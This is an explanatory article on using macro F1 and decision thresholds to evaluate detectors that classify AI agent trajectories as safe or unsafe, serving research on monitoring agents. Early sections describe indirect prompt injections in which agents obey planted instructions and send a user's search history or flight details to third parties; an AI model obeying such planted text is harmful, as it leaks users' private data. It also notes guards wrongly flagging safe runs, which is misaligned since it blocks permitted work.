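# Macro F1 for safe/unsafe classification of AI agent trajectories, and its use without threshold calibration

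## How a verdict on an agent trajectory becomes a score

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It searches files, sends email or runs code, and takes in the result before it acts again. Its trajectory is the full record of one run, including the user's instruction, the tool calls and their results, and the agent's replies. To check whether an agent did harm, developers can use a second system, called a detector, to label the trajectory safe or unsafe. Researchers test a detector on trajectories whose correct labels they already have. One measure of its performance is macro F1, the unweighted average of two F1 scores, one for the unsafe class and one for the safe class. Macro F1 depends on the threshold, the cut-off that turns a detector's score into a verdict, and studies often leave that threshold at 0.5 or wherever the detector's developers set it.

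*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes a trajectory in which a user asks an agent for their latest note about a budget. The note contains a request to email a week of Google search history to an outside address, which the user never asked for. The agent treats the request as an instruction, retrieves the history and sends it. This is called an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants a command in material that the agent will come across while doing something else. The correct label for the trajectory is unsafe.

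That label covers the whole run. The trajectory comes from *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 569 agent records in which human annotators gave each record one binary label. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives each of its 1,000 trajectories a single verdict and does not label individual steps. "Truly unsafe" always means unsafe under a particular benchmark's policy. *R-Judge*, for instance, counts a risky action as unsafe if the agent did not first ask for confirmation, even when the user requested the action. The label depends on the agent's conduct, so hostile text alone does not make a trajectory unsafe. Jiao and Anderson also collected trajectories in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing prompt injections, where a program checks whether the agent completed the planted task. If the agent ignores the injection, the trajectory is safe even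 though it still contains the hostile sentence.

### From a score to a verdict

A probe is a small classifier fitted on the internal activations of a language model, the vectors of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Jiao and Anderson pass the trajectory through a model whose weights they leave unchanged, collect the activations of one layer into a vector x, and compute

s = σ(u·x + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

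The weights u and the constant c come from logistic regression on labelled trajectories. For Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, the probe has 5,121 parameters. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so s has the form of a probability that the trajectory is unsafe. The probe flags the trajectory when s exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when u·x + c is positive. This threshold is explicit, and anyone who runs the probe can change it.

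The threshold is harder to see in a guard model, which is a language model trained to output a safety label for what it reads. Jiao and Anderson test LlamaGuard3-8B and Qwen3Guard-4B, whose developers built them to moderate content, and AgentDoG-4B, a guard for agent trajectories. At the point where the label is due, the guard computes a raw score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities. Greedy decoding then outputs the most probable token. If the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" alone are rescaled to sum to one, the probability of "unsafe" becomes σ(z_unsafe − z_safe), the same function as in the probe. It exceeds 0.5 exactly when "unsafe" has the larger logit, so a guard that outputs the likelier of the two words applies an implicit threshold of 0.5 between them. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.45 and "safe"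 0.55, the guard outputs "safe", and a record of only that word omits the 0.45.

The one-half rule holds only for guards with two labels. Qwen3Guard has a third, "controversial", which Jiao and Anderson count as unsafe. Suppose the guard assigns 0.40 to safe, 0.35 to controversial and 0.25 to unsafe. Greedy decoding outputs "safe", although the two labels that count as unsafe total 0.60. With three labels, a combined unsafe score of up to two thirds can still produce a safe verdict. Such details are part of a guard's released decision rule, which is the method its developers published for turning its output into a verdict.

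An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that a researcher prompts for a verdict. Yuan and colleagues first asked the judge to analyze whether the agent's actions were safe, then to answer with the single word "safe" or "unsafe". This verdict has no score, so there is no threshold to adjust, but changing the prompt can have a similar effect. With their basic prompt, a 2024 version of ChatGPT caught 39% of the unsafe records and wrongly flagged 37% of the safe ones. When they added a list of risk types to the prompt, those shares rose to 82% and 57%. When they added two worked examples instead, the shares fell to 11% and 2%. This resembles lowering and then raising a threshold, but nobody could have predicted the size of each shift.

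Detectors can disagree completely about the same trajectory. Jiao and Anderson showed four detectors the budget-note run one step at a time. Their own detector, TACIT, which reads activations as a probe does, rose to 0.98 as soon as the agent searched for the note and stayed above its threshold from then on. AgentDoG-4B scored 1.00 on the user's harmless opening request, and again from the retrieval of the search history onward. Qwen3Guard-4B scored 0.00 at every step. LlamaGuard3-8B crossed the threshold while the agent was retrieving the history, then fell to 0.15 when the agent sent it out. A threshold of 0.1 would have flagged that last step, but it would also flag every safe trajectory that scores between 0.1 and 0.5.

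### Counting hits and errors

Each trajectory has a true label and a verdict, which together give four possible outcomes. A true positive is an unsafe trajectory that the detector flags, and a false negative is an unsafe one that it misses. *TRACE* (2026) describes a miss that closely resembles the budget note. A user asks an agent to read an email about a project, the email contains an instruction to send a summary of the user's flight to a third party, and the agent sends it. Both detectors under test labelled the run safe.

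A false positive is a safe trajectory that the detector flags. Yuan and colleagues give an example from GPT-4o. A user asked the agent to share a customer list with a marketing agency and to check it for sensitive data. The agent found names and phone numbers in the file and stopped to ask for confirmation. The annotators considered this safe. GPT-4o's analysis described the actions as generally safe but listed several potential concerns and gave the verdict "unsafe". A true negative is a safe trajectory that the detector does not flag.

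Suppose a test set holds 100 trajectories, of which 20 are unsafe, and a detector produces these counts:

| | Flagged unsafe | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 14 true positives (TP) | 6 false negatives (FN) | 20 |
| Truly safe | 16 false positives (FP) | 64 true negatives (TN) | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

All the measures below come from these four counts.

| Measure | What it is | Calculation | Value |
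|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of trajectories that are truly unsafe | 20 / 100 | 0.20 |
| Recall, or true positive rate | share of unsafe trajectories that the detector flags | 14 / 20 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | share of safe trajectories that the detector flags | 16 / 80 | 0.20 |
| Precision | share of flagged trajectories that are truly unsafe | 14 / 30 | 0.47 |
| Unsafe-class F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 28 / 50 | 0.56 |
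| Safe-class F1 | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 128 / 150 | 0.85 |
| Macro F1 | average of the two F1 scores | (0.56 + 0.853) / 2 | 0.71 |

The base rate of unsafe trajectories is a property of the dataset, not the detector. It is about 53% in R-Judge and 18% in Jiao and Anderson's AgentDojo trajectories. Recall is computed only from unsafe trajectories and the false positive rate only from safe ones, so adding more safe trajectories of the same kind to the test set would leave both roughly unchanged. Precision would fall, because the detector would flag some of the new trajectories and all of those flags would be false positives.

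F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is equivalent to the formula in the table. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two values. Li and colleagues measured a precision of 85.7% and a recall of 3.8% for LlamaGuard3-8B on ATBench. The guard was usually right when it flagged a trajectory, but it flagged almost none of the unsafe ones. Its F1 is 7.3%, while the ordinary average of its precision and recall is about 45%.

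The safe-class F1 uses the same calculation with the classes swapped. Precision is the share of "safe" verdicts that are correct, 64 of 70, and recall is the share of safe trajectories that the detector labels safe, 64 of 80. Macro F1 weights the two classes equally, even though four fifths of the trajectories in the example are safe.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading when one class is rare, because a detector can score well by getting only the common class right. The detector in the example has an accuracy of 0.78, while one that always answers "safe" has 0.80, even though it misses every unsafe trajectory. On the AgentDojo trajectories, where 369 of 2,075 are unsafe, always answering "safe" would be right 82% of the time. Jiao and Anderson give class imbalance as their reason for reporting macro F1.

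Papers on agent safety use "F1" to mean different things, and the resulting scores can differ greatly. Yuan and colleagues rank models by the F1 of the unsafe class, and Li and colleagues also treat unsafe as the positive class. Li and colleagues report an F1 of 7.3% for LlamaGuard3-8B on ATBench, while Jiao and Anderson report a macro F1 of 39.8% for the same guard on the same benchmark. The two groups ran the guard separately, so their verdicts may differ, but most of the gap comes from including the safe class in the average.

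Balanced accuracy and AUROC are two alternatives. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, here (0.70 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.75. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random unsafe trajectory a higher score than a random safe one, and guessing would give 0.5. AUROC needs no threshold, but it does need the detector's scores, which a table of counts does not contain.

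Jiao and Anderson used a paired relative of AUROC to test whether a guard's errors come from how it orders its scores. They took pairs of trajectories that differ only in the description of the tool the agent calls, and counted how often the unsafe trajectory received the higher score. All three guards scored at or below chance. Moving the threshold is unlikely to help much when a detector orders trajectories no better than chance, but it is the first thing to check if the ordering is good and the verdicts are still poor.

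### Two meanings of "calibration"

Probability calibration adjusts the scores themselves, so that about 70% of the trajectories scored 0.7 are unsafe. Suppose a detector scores 100 trajectories near 0.7, but only 40 of them are unsafe. Calibration would map 0.7 to about 0.4. If the threshold stays at 0.5, the verdict on those trajectories changes from unsafe to safe.

Threshold calibration chooses the threshold using labelled data kept separate from the test data, without changing the scores. Suppose a guard gives unsafe trajectories scores between 0.30 and 0.40, and safe ones scores below 0.20. Its AUROC is a perfect 1.0, but it flags nothing at a threshold of 0.5. After seeing the scores on the separate labelled data, a researcher would set the threshold at 0.25, and the guard would then classify every trajectory correctly. Its scores would still be just as wrong if read as probabilities,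 because every trajectory that scores 0.35 is unsafe.

Jiao and Anderson call a guard's threshold "calibrated" when they choose it for each benchmark using that benchmark's training and validation trajectories, then apply it once to the test trajectories. For their plain probe, they used validation data to select the layer, the method of pooling activations and the strength of regularisation, but fixed the threshold at 0.5. The probe's macro F1 is therefore uncalibrated with respect to the threshold, although labelled data shaped nearly everything else about the probe.

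## What macro F1 rewards and what it hides

After a researcher has settled on a threshold and run the detector, four counts describe its verdicts on a test set. Macro F1 turns the four into one number. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, a position paper on how to choose LLM judges, write it directly in terms of the counts:

macro F1 = TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + TN / (2TN + FP + FN).

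The left-hand term is half the unsafe-class F1 and the right-hand term is half the safe-class F1, so each contributes at most 0.5. Misses (FN) and false alarms (FP) appear in both denominators, so an error on either class lowers both terms.

### Success on both classes

Macro F1 is the same whether "safe" or "unsafe" is treated as the positive class. Switching the positive class swaps TP with TN and FP with FN, which only changes the order of the two per-class F1 scores being averaged. F1 for the positive class alone can change, so two teams with identical verdicts can report different F1 scores because they chose different positive classes.

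Unsafe-class F1 also leaves out the true negatives, which here are the safe runs correctly classified as safe. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, point out that this is useful in information retrieval, where a search engine should get no credit for the millions of irrelevant documents it did not return. An agent's safe runs do matter, because somebody wanted them to finish. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, notes that a guard that does badly on permitted actions stops the agent from continuing its task.

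The clearest argument for macro F1 comes from detectors that give every trajectory the same verdict. Let p be the base rate and N the number of trajectories. A detector that always answers "safe" has no true or false positives, pN misses and (1 − p)N true negatives. The unsafe term is zero, and the safe term gives

always safe: (1 − p) / (2(1 − p) + p) = (1 − p) / (2 − p).

A detector that always answers "unsafe" has pN true positives, (1 − p)N false alarms and no true negatives, so

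always unsafe: p / (2p + (1 − p)) = p / (1 + p).

Both expressions stay below 0.5 as long as the test set contains trajectories of both classes. The second detector's unsafe-class F1 is 2p / (1 + p), twice its macro F1, and it approaches 1 as unsafe trajectories become more common.

| Base rate | Always safe, macro F1 | Always unsafe, macro F1 | Always unsafe, unsafe-class F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
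| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

At a base rate of 0.75, a detector that labels every trajectory unsafe gets an unsafe-class F1 of 0.86. A mediocre detector that correctly labels 675 of 750 unsafe trajectories and 125 of 250 safe ones gets 0.87. Unsafe-class F1 therefore barely separates the mediocre detector from the useless one on such a test set, whereas their macro F1 scores are 0.71 and 0.43.

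Some guards do give nearly constant verdicts in practice. *AgentDoG* (2026), which introduced the guard of that name, reports that ShieldGemma, a guard model not designed for agents, had a recall below 10% on agent trajectories. A guard like this labels nearly all unsafe trajectories safe, so its F1 on the unsafe class is close to zero. Even with a perfect F1 on the safe class, its macro F1 could not be far above 0.5.

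Random guessing runs into the same ceiling. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, works out the score of a detector that ignores its input and assigns labels at random. If it flags a share z of the trajectories, its macro F1 on a large test set comes to

pz / (p + z) + (1 − p)(1 − z) / ((1 − p) + (1 − z)).

The left-hand term is half the harmonic mean of p and z, and the right-hand term is half the harmonic mean of 1 − p and 1 − z. A harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so the total cannot exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only when z equals p. With a base rate of 0.20, a guesser that flags one trajectory in five scores 0.50, and one that flags half of them scores 0.45. Macro F1 therefore lacks a constant baseline, the property that all guessers get the same score. Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Good Classification Measures and How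 to Find Them*, consider this perhaps the most important of the less obvious properties. They also prove that no measure can both have a constant baseline and be convertible into a mathematical distance, so every measure lacks at least one of the two. Macro F1 still limits guessers to 0.5 on every dataset with two classes.

A high macro F1 guarantees that neither class has a very low F1. Neither class can have an F1 above 1, so a macro F1 of M means that each class has an F1 of at least 2M − 1. This minimum is 0.80 for a detector with a macro F1 of 0.90, 0.60 for one at 0.80, and 0.12 for one at 0.56.

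Opitz tests common metrics for five properties, and macro F1 has four of them:

- Monotonicity: an additional correct verdict never lowers the score, and an additional error never raises it.
- Class sensitivity: the effect of a verdict can depend on the class involved, which is never the case with accuracy.
- Class decomposability: the score is an unweighted mean of scores for the individual classes.
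- Chance correction: there is a known upper limit on what guessing can earn.

Of the five properties, macro F1 lacks only prevalence invariance, meaning that the score would not change if unsafe trajectories became more or less common while the detector's recall and false positive rate stayed the same. In Opitz's comparison, only balanced accuracy and two close variants of it have all five. Weighted F1 averages the class scores in proportion to the size of each class. It is class-sensitive but has none of the other four properties, and an extra error can raise it.

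### Different detectors with the same score

Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022), in *Never Mind the Metrics*, observe that the four counts in a confusion matrix with a fixed total can vary in three independent ways, so any single number loses information. Hand and colleagues reduce this to two for detectors tested on the same data, because the numbers of safe and unsafe trajectories are then also fixed. The numbers of misses and false alarms therefore fully describe a detector's results on that data. Macro F1 combines these two numbers into one, so it loses some of that information.

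Here are two detectors tested on 500 unsafe and 500 safe trajectories:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 50 | 150 |
| False alarms | 150 | 50 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Unsafe-class F1 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Safe-class F1 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Macro F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The tie is exact because macro F1 treats the two classes symmetrically, which counted in its favour above. When the classes are the same size, swapping the numbers of misses and false alarms has the same effect on the counts as swapping the labels, which leaves macro F1 unchanged. But anyone who had to use one of these detectors would care which one it was. B lets through three times as many unsafe runs as A. A wrongly flags 30% of safe runs, which may be tolerable if a flag only queues the run for human review, but probably isn't if a flag aborts it. Hand and colleagues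 contrast fraud detection, where the two classes usually call for different treatment, with a speech recogniser that only has to tell "yes" from "no". Detecting unsafe trajectories is much more like detecting fraud.

*OSGuard* scores individual actions in three classes: allowed, unrelated to the task, and unsafe. In its comparison, a guard called DeAction reaches a macro F1 of 0.56 even though it misses about four in five unsafe actions. Its precision on unsafe actions is 0.82 and its recall is 0.21, which gives an F1 of 0.33 for that class. The other two classes average roughly 0.68 and raise the macro score. The prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 guardrail in the same comparison has a recall of 0.48 on unsafe actions. Averaging over three classes makes this kind of failure easier to overlook because the unsafe class has only a third of the weight, but it can also happen with two classes, where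 an unsafe-class F1 of 0.33 and a safe-class F1 of 0.79 also average to 0.56.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, works through another three-class example, in which 80 of 100 verdicts are correct and one class has a recall of 50%. Macro F1 is 75.7%, a little below the 80% accuracy. The gap suggests that a small class is classified poorly, but a reader would need the per-class scores to identify it, which would add one line to a table.

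A macro F1 of 0.80 is also hard to interpret on its own. Hand and colleagues note that F1, as a harmonic mean of two probabilities, is not the probability of any event, and neither is the average of two F1 scores. For a single class, they convert F1 to a proportion with the formula F1 / (2 − F1). An unsafe-class F1 of 0.71 becomes 0.55, which means that the detector correctly flagged 55% of the trajectories that were unsafe, flagged or both.

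Lovell and colleagues argue that uncertainty from a limited test set can easily exceed the differences between classifiers, so a small difference in scores may mean nothing. For example, a detector might have a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 on a test set of 180 unsafe and 820 safe trajectories. If the trajectories are independent draws, the 95% margin of error is about ±6 percentage points for recall and ±0.03 for macro F1. The uncertainty in recall comes mostly from having so few unsafe examples, so the total of 1,000 trajectories can make the test look more precise than it is.

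### The price of a miss

Macro F1 weights misses and false alarms differently when the classes differ in size. The detector just described has TP = 144, FN = 36, FP = 82 and TN = 738, and its macro F1 is 0.818. One more miss lowers the score by 0.0019, and one more false alarm lowers it by 0.0012. A miss therefore lowers the score about 1.6 times as much as a false alarm, although no one chose that ratio.

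To see where it comes from, start with a single class. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, rewrites F1 in terms of its shortfall from a perfect score. For the unsafe class,

1 − F1 = (FP + FN) / (number truly unsafe + number flagged).

In 1 − F1 for the unsafe class, misses and false alarms count equally in the numerator, but the denominator grows with the number of flags. If two detectors make the same total number of errors, the one that flags more has the higher unsafe-class F1. Ferrer finds this odd, since flagging more trajectories is no merit in itself. Safe-class F1 is higher for the detector that clears more. Macro F1 averages the two scores, and these opposing effects cancel only when the scores are equal.

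The size of what remains is easy to calculate. Let E be the total number of errors, u the shortfall of the unsafe-class F1 from 1, and s the shortfall of the safe-class F1. Holding the class sizes fixed and differentiating, one finds that an additional miss lowers the sum of the two F1 scores by (u + s)(1 + u − s) / E, while an additional false alarm lowers it by (u + s)(1 − u + s) / E. Dividing one by the other gives

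price of a miss, in false alarms = (1 + d) / (1 − d), where d = safe-class F1 − unsafe-class F1.

In the example, the class scores are 0.926 and 0.709, so their difference d is 0.217. Misclassifying a trajectory from the lower-scoring class therefore reduces macro F1 about 1.55 times as much as misclassifying one from the higher-scoring class. Recomputing macro F1 after adding one error of each kind separately gives a ratio of 1.56.

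How much a miss lowers macro F1, relative to a false alarm, depends on the detector as well as the data. Suppose another detector has the same 82 false alarms on the same test set but misses 90 of the 180 unsafe trajectories. Its two class F1 scores are further apart, and one miss now lowers macro F1 as much as about 2.2 false alarms. For a nearly perfect detector, the class scores are almost equal and the two errors lower macro F1 by about the same amount. The relative weight of the two errors can therefore differ between detectors in the same column of a results table. A false alarm can also lower macro F1 more than a miss does. For the detector above that caught 675 of 750 unsafe trajectories and cleared half of the 250 safe ones, it lowers the score nearly twice as much, because the safe class has the lower F1. A researcher who chooses the threshold to maximise macro F1 is weighting errors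 in these ratios, whether or not they suit the application.

Hu and Dong (2014), in *A study on cost behaviors of binary classification measures in class-imbalanced problems*, take the view that every classification measure implies costs for the two errors, even when its user states none. They analyse twelve measures, though not macro F1. Accuracy gives both errors the same cost. Balanced accuracy weights each error by the inverse of its class's share of the data. For ordinary F1, *Cost-Sensitive Feature Selection by Optimizing F-Measures* (2019) uses costs that move with the score: at an F1 of r, a miss costs 2 − r and a false alarm costs r. Applied to the detector with 36 misses and 82 false alarms, these rules give very different prices:

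| Measure | False alarms that cost as much as one miss |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.0 |
| Macro F1 | 1.6 |
| Unsafe-class F1 | 1.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 4.6 |

Hu and Dong call a measure proper for imbalanced data only if it penalizes a mistake on the small class more than a mistake on the large one. F1 fails this test under their approximation because it penalizes both mistakes equally. The approximation keeps only the leading terms and is accurate when errors are few. The two penalties also become nearly equal under macro F1 when errors are few. Macro F1 therefore protects a rare unsafe class fairly well when detectors are poor, but hardly at all when they are very good.

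The relative weight macro F1 gives to misses and false alarms can decide which of two judges scores higher. Collot and colleagues tested two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a policy. Judge A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B missed 36 and raised 69. B therefore had 16 more misses and 64 fewer false alarms, or four fewer false alarms for each additional miss. At error counts close to these, macro F1 weights a miss about as heavily as 2.7 false alarms, so B scores higher, at 0.71 to A's 0.68. A is the better choice for someone who thinks a missed violation is worse than four false alarms.

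*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends against F-scores partly for this reason, and proposes that researchers state a cost for each kind of error and report the average cost. Ferrer divides that average by the cost of the cheaper constant verdict (flagging everything or flagging nothing), so a result above 1 means the detector is worse than no detector. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the detector with 36 misses and 82 false alarms has a total cost of 442. Flagging everything would cost 820, so the ratio is 0.54. However, benchmark builders rarely know who will use a detector or what a miss will cost those users. This is a fair reason to report results at several costs, or to publish the four counts and let readers apply their own costs. It is a weaker reason to use macro F1, which implicitly sets costs that depend on the scores of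 the detector being tested.

### Two formulas with one name

All of the above assumes that "macro F1" means the average of the class F1 scores. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found a second formula in use under the same name. It averages precision over the classes, averages recall over the classes, and takes the harmonic mean of the two results:

- average of F1 scores: (F1 of unsafe + F1 of safe) / 2
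- F1 of averages: 2P̄R̄ / (P̄ + R̄), where P̄ is mean precision and R̄ is mean recall.

The difference between the two formulas is slight for many detectors. The worked example in the previous section scores 0.71 when the per-class F1 scores are averaged and 0.72 when F1 is computed from average precision and average recall. Opitz and Burst prove that the second score is never lower than the first, and that the two are equal only when precision equals recall in every class. With two classes, this requires equal numbers of misses and false alarms.

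The proof expresses the gap between the two formulas using, for each pair of classes x and y, the square of P_x R_y − P_y R_x divided by positive quantities, so the gap is never negative. It grows as one class approaches a precision of 1 and a recall of 0 while the other approaches a precision of 0 and a recall of 1. Both F1 scores then approach 0, while mean precision and mean recall both approach 0.5, so the two formulas can differ by almost 0.5.

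One of their numerical examples, adapted to safe and unsafe trajectories, is a detector that flags all 100 unsafe trajectories and 10,000 of the 10,100 safe ones. Precision is about 1% and recall is 100% on the unsafe class, while precision is 100% and recall is about 1% on the safe class. Each class has an F1 of about 0.02, so the average of the two F1 scores is also about 0.02. The F1 computed from average precision and average recall is 0.505.

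The F1 of averages can favor guards that flag too little as well as overcautious ones. Suppose a guard labels every trajectory safe in a set of 20 unsafe and 80 safe ones. Both formulas give 0.44. If the guard instead flags a single trajectory, correctly, its unsafe-class precision rises from zero to 100%, although its recall is only 5%. The average of F1 scores rises to 0.49, and the F1 of averages rises to 0.66. Li and colleagues measured this pattern of high precision and almost no recall for LlamaGuard3-8B on agent trajectories, so the choice of formula could make a large difference to such a guard's score.

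The choice of formula can also change which classifier ranks higher. Opitz and Burst compare two classifiers, the second of which leans more heavily towards one class. The second scores higher than the first by the F1 of averages (0.55 to 0.50) but slightly lower by the average of F1 scores (0.48 to 0.49). They also ran a classifier that guesses at random on 1,000 simulated datasets with classes split 95 to 5. Its highest score was about 0.41 by the average of F1 scores and 0.56 by the F1 of averages. They recommend the average of F1 scores because researchers usually use macro F1 to give rare and common classes equal weight, and they ask researchers to at least state which formula they used.

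Opitz later identified another flaw in the second formula. It does not break down into a score for each class, so a reader cannot trace a low result to the class responsible. Opitz also cites a case where confusion between the two formulas had practical consequences. A team in a 2023 shared task, a competition in which research groups submit systems for the same problem, trained and validated its system with one macro F1 and learned afterwards that the organisers had scored it with the other.

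## Where the best threshold lies, and when 0.5 is not it

A threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest errors if a detector's scores are true probabilities, so that, for example, 30% of the trajectories it scores at 0.3 are unsafe. Labelling those trajectories safe is wrong 30% of the time, and labelling them unsafe is wrong 70% of the time. Unsafe becomes the likelier label only when the score is above 0.5, so the detector should flag only those trajectories.

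The argument assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If one miss costs as much as r false alarms, then labelling a trajectory safe when it has probability q of being unsafe carries an expected cost of qr, and flagging it carries an expected cost of 1 − q. Flagging is cheaper when

q > 1 / (1 + r).

With r = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with r = 10 it is 1/11, or about 0.09. It depends only on the costs, not on the quality of the detector or the other trajectories in the test set.

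F1 scores work differently. For example, a detector might give only four scores, each equal to the share of trajectories at that score that are unsafe. Out of 1,000 trajectories, it scores 100 at 0.70, 100 at 0.45, 100 at 0.25 and 700 at 0.03, so 161 are unsafe. Choosing a threshold then means choosing how many of the four groups to flag.

| Lowest score flagged | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Unsafe-class F1 | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
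|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 91 | 30 | 121 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 0.45 | 46 | 85 | 131 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 21 | 160 | 181 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 839 | 839 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags only the first group and makes the fewest errors. Both F1 measures are highest when it flags the second group too, and balanced accuracy is highest when it also flags the third.

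### The best threshold for unsafe-class F1

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that when scores are true probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. The reason is easiest to see by writing F1 as a ratio:

unsafe-class F1 = 2TP / (number truly unsafe + number flagged).

Flagging one more trajectory, with probability q of being unsafe, adds 2q on average to the numerator of F1 and exactly 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 if 2q is greater than the current F1, so the trajectory is worth flagging if q is greater than F1/2. At the best threshold, F1 is at its maximum, so that threshold is half the maximum F1.

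In the example, the best F1 is 0.64, so the best threshold is half that, 0.32, which falls between the groups at 0.45 and 0.25. The detector from the previous section with 36 misses and 82 false alarms has an unsafe-class F1 of 0.71. If that is the highest F1 it can reach at any threshold, its best threshold is about 0.35. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, the best threshold is never above 0.5, and it is lower for detectors with a lower best F1.

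This matches the costs given earlier for F1. At a score of F, a miss costs 2 − F and a false alarm costs F, so the cost rule gives a threshold of F/2. But nobody knows F until the detector has been tuned. *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) shows that maximising F1 is equivalent to minimising a weighted sum of errors whose weights are unknown in advance. It proposes training several classifiers with different weights and keeping the one with the highest F1.

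Because the threshold depends on the best achievable F1, it also depends on the rest of the test set. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. If that is the highest probability in the set, maximising F1 means flagging the item. If there are many other items, all with a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3, the threshold is 1/3, and the same item should not be flagged. This is odd for a safety check, since whether an agent's run gets flagged would depend on which other runs were in the set.

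The theorem also implies that a detector that gives every trajectory the same score gets its best expected F1 by flagging everything. If it flags *c* trajectories at random from a set with *a* unsafe trajectories and a base rate of *b*, its expected F1 is about 2*bc* / (*a* + *c*), which rises as *c* grows. With 20 unsafe trajectories out of 100, flagging 10 gives 0.13 and flagging all 100 gives 0.33.

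Lipton and colleagues saw this happen when they assigned 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles. Their classifier had almost no information about the term "Platypus", so maximising F1 set that term's threshold at about 0.0002. The classifier assigned several rare terms like this one to more than a third of the test articles. Their measure was also called macro F1, but it averaged the positive-class F1 of thousands of terms, so it did not count the articles from which a term was correctly left off.

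### What a wrong threshold costs

Chzhen (2019), in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*, shows how much F1 a threshold loses by being in the wrong place. Rescaled to the usual definition of F1, the loss is

2 × (sum of |q − θ| over the trajectories that get the wrong verdict) / (number truly unsafe + number flagged),

where θ is the best threshold and a "wrong" verdict is one that differs from the verdict at θ. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 leaves out the 100 trajectories at 0.45, each of which is 0.13 above the best threshold. The loss is 2 × 100 × 0.13 / 261, or 0.10, which is the difference between 0.64 and 0.54 in the table. If a detector scores nearly everything close to 0 or 1, few trajectories lie between θ and 0.5, and the choice between them hardly matters.

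Chzhen also gives an equation that the threshold must satisfy:

θ × base rate = average of max(q − θ, 0) over all trajectories.

The equation has exactly one solution. The base rate is the average of q, so the equation uses only probabilities. Anyone with trustworthy probabilities could find the threshold from unlabelled trajectories, which are much cheaper to collect than labelled ones.

Guard scores are often unreliable as probabilities, as AgentDoG-4B's score of 1.00 for the harmless opening request in the budget-note run showed. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012) prove in *Optimizing F-Measures* that any score that ranks items in the same order as their true probabilities can still reach the best achievable F1 with the right threshold. But that threshold is then no longer F1/2 on the detector's own scale, and someone has to find it with labelled data. An earlier method trained a model to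 maximise an approximation of F1 and then cut its output at 0.5. Ye and colleagues saw no apparent reason for that value and tuned the threshold on training data instead.

Their proof assumes a correct ranking. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues argue that tuning the threshold of an ordinary classifier gives a suboptimal F1 on finite data, and that weighting the two types of error unequally during training can do better. The two results are compatible because a linear probe may not be able to represent the true probabilities, so its ranking may be wrong. Moving the threshold leaves the trajectories in the same order, but changing the error weights can reorder them.

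A small labelled sample can also give a bad threshold. Lipton and colleagues consider a detector whose scores are pure noise, for which flagging everything is best in the long run. In any one sample, the top-scoring item is truly positive with probability b, the base rate. If it is positive and the sample has fewer than about (1 − b)/b² items, flagging only that item gives a higher F1 than flagging everything. At a base rate of 5%, this limit is about 380 trajectories. A threshold tuned on such a sample would be far too high.

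### The best threshold for macro F1

Lipton and colleagues' theorem covers the F1 of a single class. A similar argument works for binary macro F1, but the derivation below starts from the definition rather than a published theorem.

Express all counts as shares of the test set. Let t be the share of trajectories that are unsafe and flagged, v the share that are safe and labelled safe, and s the base rate plus the share flagged. The unsafe-class F1 is then 2t/s and the safe-class F1 is 2v/(2 − s), so

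macro F1 = t/s + v/(2 − s).

Now flag a small additional share ε of the trajectories, each with probability q of being unsafe. This raises t by qε, lowers v by (1 − q)ε and raises s by ε. Macro F1 changes by approximately ε times

q/s − t/s² − (1 − q)/(2 − s) + v/(2 − s)².

Setting this to zero, multiplying by s(2 − s)/2 and solving for q gives the threshold:

q* = ½ [(2 − s) · F1(unsafe)/2 + s · (1 − F1(safe)/2)].

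There is a simpler form. By Ferrer's rewriting of F1, s(1 − F1(unsafe)) and (2 − s)(1 − F1(safe)) both equal the share of errors. Substituting this into the formula gives

q* = ½ − ½ [F1(safe) − F1(unsafe)].

The best threshold for macro F1 is therefore 0.5 minus half the gap between the two class scores, or (1 − d)/2, where d is the gap. As a check, the previous section found that a miss lowers macro F1 as much as (1 + d)/(1 − d) false alarms, and putting that ratio into the cost rule gives the same threshold.

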